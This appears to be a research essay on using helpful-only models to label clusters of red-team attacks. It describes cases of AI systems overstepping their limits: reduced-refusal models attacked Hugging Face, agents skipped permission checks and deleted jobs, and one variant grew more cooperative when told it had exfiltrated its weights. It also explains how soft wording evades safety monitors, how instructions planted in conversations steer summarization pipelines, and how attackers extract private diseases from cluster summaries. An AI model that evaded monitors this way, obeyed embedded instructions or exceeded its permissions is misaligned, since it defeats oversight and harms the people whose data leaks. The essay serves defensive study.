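| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did better on the requests that Gemma refused anyway. Combining monitors helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than they would by chance.

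Measurements inside Gemma point to a shared cause. Its harm score for the 344 requests was lower in the softer version than in the blunt one, by 3.8 times the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect requests to Qwen3Guard's internal numbers without altering the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the monitor was reacting largely to bluntness itself.

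The main findings also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, but the internal measurements of the attacked model come from Gemma alone. All the requests were single messages in English, and language models wrote the reworded versions. The study tested whether models would answer or flag a request, but a model asked explicitly to describe an attack might look harder for its purpose.

The two studies can be reconciled because they changed different things. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm score for the same text stayed nearly constant when they changed the model, whereas Karne kept the same model and found that its score fell when the text changed. If both results carry over to labelling, a model with its refusals removed should label blunt attacks that it used to reject, and it should already recognize what is harmful about them. But the ordinary model may have been answering softly worded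 attacks and describing them as harmless, and a model with fewer refusals could do the same.

In the bank example, an ordinary labelling model might refuse to label the conversation in which an attacker demands a scam text, but summarize a politely worded request for "a reassuring message from the fraud team" as help with customer service. Switching to a helpful-only model would get the first conversation labelled but leave the second mislabelled. A researcher who saw the refusals disappear might then think the problem was solved.

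Karne's results also suggest that safety classifier scores are a less reliable way to notice a dangerous cluster with a mild name. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. If the labelling model and the classifier both react to bluntness, they will often miss the same attacks. A researcher should at least run the classifier on the original attacks rather than the summaries, because a summary that softened an attack could also hide it from the classifier.

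Training on varied wording can help. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 requests. When tested on other requests, it flagged 98% of the indirect ones that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but also 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at every level of bluntness to the training data changed these rates to 89% and 1.1%. A developer could train a labelling model in a similar way, pairing polite and blunt versions of an attack with the same plain description and including harmless lookalikes with harmless descriptions. Karne did not test this, since the monitors were trained to give verdicts rather than write summaries.

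### Refusing less and describing better

A useful label requires the model to answer, recognize the harm and state it plainly. The share of attacks that get one is

U = a × r × w,

where a is the share that the model answers, r is the share of those in which it recognizes the harm, and w is the share of recognized cases that it describes plainly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 90%, r = 85% and w = 80%. Then 61% of the attacks get a useful label. If the model stops refusing and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 68%. If it keeps refusing a tenth of the attacks but describes 95% of the recognized cases plainly, the figure rises to 73%. In this example, better wording is worth more than removing every refusal.

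Fewer refusals may also improve w. If safety training teaches a model both to refuse and to use cautious language, a version without that training could write more plainly. But other causes of vague names would remain, such as privacy instructions, unrepresentative samples and slang the model can't interpret. A helpful-only model may also produce broad titles because its training rewarded tidy summaries.

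Tamkin and colleagues checked names written by ordinary Claude models but did not compare them with names from a helpful-only version. The later tests on Bluesky posts and with Gemini 3.5 Flash did not make this comparison either. These studies therefore leave open whether a helpful-only model names clusters of attacks better.

A developer with both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of a model could test this directly. The two versions should come from the same base model and receive the same attacks and prompts. People would sort the attacks by purpose beforehand so that differences in clustering could not affect the names. Each version would summarize the attacks and then name the groups twice, once from each set of summaries, giving four sets of names. Readers who didn't know which version had written a name would judge whether it stated the harm and whether it exaggerated. If names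 improved only with the helpful-only summaries, the ordinary model was leaving out the harm when it summarized. If the helpful-only version wrote better names from either set of summaries, the problem was in the naming step.

The main comparison should use only attacks that both versions summarized, with refusals counted separately. Otherwise the helpful-only model could score higher just by answering more often, even if its descriptions were no plainer.

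## Risks of using models that do not refuse

A helpful-only model that summarizes a scam for a researcher will also write a scam for anyone else who has access to it. A laboratory that removes refusals and filters therefore has to prevent misuse by other means.

### Use for other purposes

A staff member, or an intruder with a stolen password, could copy the wording of an attack in the collection and ask the model to produce the material the attack was written to obtain.

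Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a reduced-refusal variant of Claude Opus 4.6 that refused almost nothing, apart from rare cases involving suicide methods or the handling of model weights (the model's parameters). It seldom refused even when its system prompt told it to. A prompt that says "refuse everything else" therefore can't confine such a model to labelling, so the software around the model has to impose the limit.

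Training a model to refuse less in one setting can also change its behaviour more widely than intended. Anthropic lightly retrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work, and the retrained model cooperated more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had meant to change. A developer who trained a model to accept only labelling requests would have to check for the same problem.

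Anthropic uses its reduced-refusal models to test for dangerous capabilities, produce training data for its filters, and simulate users with dangerous knowledge. It does not generally use them for programming or ordinary advice. For its more capable production models, it vets users by hand before exempting them from the filters and has controls against theft of the weights.

Those controls had a large gap when the February report came out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes how Anthropic described the gap in its second risk report, published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had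 switched off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but staff read only conversations the model had flagged, and it may have missed politely worded requests, as the monitors in Karne's study did.

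A few contractors at data-labelling vendors also exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access the same day. In both cases, the models had no blocking filter but could still refuse. A helpful-only model without the filter would have lacked both protections.

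A thief who copied the weights of a model that does not refuse could run it anywhere, without access controls. The weights of an ordinary model are also dangerous, because a thief could train the refusals away, as Zhao and colleagues did with small models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so in a laboratory that uses one, the recorded attacks and the model's summaries of them are more valuable to a thief than the weights.

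### Instructions inside the attacks

The labelling model reads text written to make models follow an attacker's instructions. A safety-trained model that mistakes those instructions for its own task will often refuse, which spoils the label but does no other harm. A helpful-only model that makes the same mistake could follow them, for example by writing a fake bank message in the summary field. If the pipeline also gives the model tools for sending email or running code, the mistake could affect people outside the laboratory.

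Some collections consist entirely of instructions meant to make models act, such as the hidden commands for AI agents that Dziemian and colleagues labelled. An attack could also contain an instruction to describe it as harmless. If the labelling model obeyed, the result would look like a normal summary, so the error would be harder to notice than a scam message in the wrong field.

Annamalai and colleagues showed that text inside conversations can steer this kind of pipeline. They inserted instructions into conversations processed by their own copy of Clio and influenced both the summaries and the cluster descriptions, with models from four families. They wrote those instructions for Clio's stages, whereas most red-team attacks are written for the target model and so should succeed less often against a labelling model.

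It is less clear whether a helpful-only model is easier to steer than an ordinary one. Anthropic found its reduced-refusal variant significantly more cooperative when a system prompt described it as having already copied its weights out of the company's control. This suggests that the variant resists steering less, but the result may not apply to attacks in a labelling prompt, which appear in quoted material rather than in the model's instructions.

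Annamalai and colleagues note that software defences that separate instructions from data are mainly designed for agents and may not suit open-ended analysis of millions of conversations. It is simpler to leave the labelling model unable to do anything except return text. A model that can reach other systems may attack them, as models with reduced refusals did to Hugging Face in July 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute reported sustained, potentially harmful activity when it tested Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access.

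Agents can also do damage by accident. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let those agents skip permission checks and run without monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Labelling does not require a model to start other agents, skip permission checks, run without monitoring or delete jobs.

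### Dangerous detail in names and summaries

Few people normally see the raw attacks, but cluster names appear on dashboards, in internal reports and sometimes in published papers. A name such as "Write texts impersonating a bank to steal passcodes" gives a criminal nothing new, but the name of a cluster of chemistry attacks could identify an unregulated ingredient that attackers proposed in place of a controlled one. A prompt that demands specific cluster names makes this more likely, and a helpful-only model won't leave the detail out.

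Two studies from 2026 measured a related problem, the leakage of private information through cluster summaries. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in them with a probability of 60%. A canary is a made-up string, such as an email address, that is easy to find if it leaks. A program grouped the conversations with k-means and described each cluster by quoting representative conversations from it.

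Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96.2%) had a description that revealed at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked. The first figure is more useful to an analyst who wants to know how many descriptions are unsafe, and the second to a user who wonders about their own conversation.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted strings that matched certain patterns. After that, nothing leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test did not separate the effects of the two measures, and the deletion patterns already covered canary-like strings. Dangerous details are harder to match because they have no such fixed format. For example, a reaction temperature looks like any other temperature.

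The program used rules, not a language model, to copy text into these descriptions, and Mehta calls high leakage the expected result. The figures therefore do not measure Clio. They are more relevant to the excerpts and quoted phrases that can replace a generated name, because those also copy text from the attacks.

Annamalai and colleagues tested model-written summaries. They mixed artificial medical conversations into 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public dataset, and tried to learn the disease mentioned in each of 100 target conversations. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and added conversations designed to join the target's cluster and make the cluster's description reveal the disease. A strong language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time.

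| Models in the copy of Clio | First-stage summary revealed the disease | Attacker correct when always guessing | Attacker answered when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 39% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 51% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 49% | 39% | 17% |

When the attacker could abstain, the answers were almost always right, with one exception for Qwen. The often-quoted 65% applies to a version of Clio built from Qwen models, using prompts that nobody had adapted for them. Claude, the model Anthropic wrote the prompts for, leaked far less. Larger collections also leaked less. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases extracted fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

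The second column matters most for labelling because those details got into the summaries before any attack. The models had instructions to leave out personally identifiable information, but the prompt's examples were names, locations and contact details rather than diseases, and a summary of a medical question has to mention the medical problem. Still, a general instruction to omit sensitive details did not keep all of them out.

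Clio has a final check in which a model rates how private each description is. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 clusters whose descriptions had revealed the disease, and it flagged none. More than half got the best possible rating. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that the age, gender and symptoms were each fairly common. In combination, however, those details identified the target. Using a more capable model for the check did not help.

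Anthropic had outside testers try to identify users through Clio, but they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider outside researchers who might plant conversations, and that Clio's privacy now depends mostly on how impractical it is to plant enough of them.

These results are only an analogy for the leakage of dangerous detail. In both cases, a specific fact passes through several stages of summarizing and reaches readers who shouldn't have it. But a disease can be named in a single word, while a usable recipe needs many correct details, which suggests that recipes leak less easily. On the other hand, Clio's prompts instruct models to leave out private details, whereas a red-team prompt instructs them to be specific about harm, which could make leaks more likely. Planting invented technical details in attacks and searching the cluster names for them would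 measure this leakage directly.

A formal privacy guarantee might seem a better answer than a checking model. URANIA, a system similar to Clio, adds random noise to provide differential privacy. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one conversation, and any set S of possible outputs, its process M satisfies

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that one conversation can hardly affect what readers see. Against a version of URANIA with ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right only 48% of the time when Claude models did the labelling, compared with 100% against Clio. The formal guarantee at that setting is very weak, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the protection came from how the noise worked in practice. The method also has a drawback for red-teaming, because keeping any single conversation from affecting the output will also hide an attack that only one person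 has thought of.

### Running a model without a provider

A provider sees requests from many customers over time, so it can sometimes recognize abuse that looks harmless in any single request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases including a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users and surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. Nobody outside the laboratory monitors a locally run model, so if an employee used it to write scam messages, only the laboratory's own records could reveal the misuse.

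Having a provider doesn't guarantee that anyone is monitoring how a model is used, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed. According to thezvi, Anthropic also admits in its August report that its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes improvements to its containment and monitoring, and practices for outside evaluators.

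A laboratory that runs its own model should log every prompt and reply, with the name of the person responsible, and have someone other than the system's operator review the logs. The logs contain the attacks and everything the model wrote about them, so they need the same protection as the original collection.

### A restricted arrangement

The safest way to use a model that does not refuse is to give it one task and no means of doing anything else. The following arrangement is a proposal based on these findings, and its parts have not been tested together.

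The model runs on a machine with no internet connection and no tools. Named users with individual logins can start a labelling run, but they can't type their own prompts. The program inserts each attack into a fixed prompt and accepts only a reply in fixed fields. An employee who wanted a scam message would have to disguise the request as an attack in the collection, and the log would record it.

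Fields with a short list of permitted values offer the most protection, because they limit how much information can get out. A field with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, sorts conversations with five classifiers that have up to 333 labels each. Together these can pass on at most

5 × log₂ 333 ≈ 42 bits

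about a conversation. In a second experiment, Annamalai and colleagues hid random 24-character access keys, each worth about 124 bits, in programming conversations. Their copy of Clio, which writes free text, revealed 56 of 100 keys. The test conversations had asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, which helped the attack, but the OpenAI labels could not have carried a whole key in any case.

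A list of labels can't include hazards that nobody has thought of, though, and finding such hazards is a main reason for clustering, so the arrangement also needs one free-text field. Limiting it to about 25 words leaves enough room to state the harm but not to give a procedure. Together, the short summaries in a cluster can still reveal a procedure if each mentions a different step, so most readers should see only the cluster's name.

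A filter then checks the text before it leaves the machine. Patterns can catch email addresses, phone numbers and access keys, and a classifier can look for quantities, ingredients and working code. Clio's privacy check failed, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on this step alone. The filter should hold suspicious names back for an authorized person to read. If it deletes them or replaces them with milder ones, it brings back the problem that the helpful-only model was meant to solve.

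That person can approve two versions of each name, one for the few people who are repairing the target model and one for everybody else:

| Cluster | Name for restricted readers | Name for general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank scams | Write texts impersonating a bank to steal passcodes | The same |
| Chemical weapons | Make a nerve agent from [the ingredient, by name] | Make a nerve agent from an unregulated ingredient |
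| Stalking | Work out the daily movements of [the person, by name] | Work out a private individual's daily movements |

The general version leaves out the method or the victim but still names the harm. "Ask about chemical ingredients" would be just as safe to publish, but readers would not learn that the target model had a problem with nerve agents. Small clusters need similar care, because a minimum cluster size like Mehta's could hide the newest attacks. Readers of the restricted version should see all of these clusters.

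### Weighing misuse against a missed hazard

These precautions cost time and money and leave some risk. Using a helpful-only model is worthwhile if

p × L > q × M + c,

where p is the probability that it reveals a hazard the other methods would miss, L is the harm that finding this hazard prevents, q is the probability that someone misuses the model or its output, M is the resulting harm, and c is the cost of the arrangement. Nobody can put reliable numbers on most of these terms, but they depend on different things. The benefit grows with the number of dangerous attacks that still lack a good label. The risk of misuse depends mainly on who has access and for how long, because a few minutes with the model may be enough.

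Using a helpful-only model is rarely worth the risk when an ordinary model fails on only a few attacks. If the ordinary model fails to produce usable summaries for 40 of 10,000 attacks, a person can read those 40. If it fails on 2,000, most of them about biological weapons, reading them at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, and each reader would learn what the attackers had proposed. A helpful-only model then makes more sense, provided that it processes only those 2,000 attacks and the laboratory withdraws access when the run ends.

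The benefit also depends on whether the helpful-only model judges harm well. Anthropic found that its reduced-refusal variant judged harmful behaviour by language models differently and, when grading other models, was much more permissive of cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic does not generally use such variants for grading. Describing an attack is a different task from grading a reply, so the summaries may be unaffected. Assigning a severity score is much closer to grading, so a person or a safety-trained model should do it. The variant also invented facts slightly more often, mainly when tools or data were missing.

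A safety-trained model is enough for much red-team material. Describing scams, insults and attempts to extract a system prompt seldom requires technical detail, and many current models do it plainly. The researcher can test this on a few hundred attacks. If the model refuses few of them, refuses the dangerous kinds about as often as the rest, and labels planted attacks with names that state the harm, there is little reason to use a model that does not refuse.
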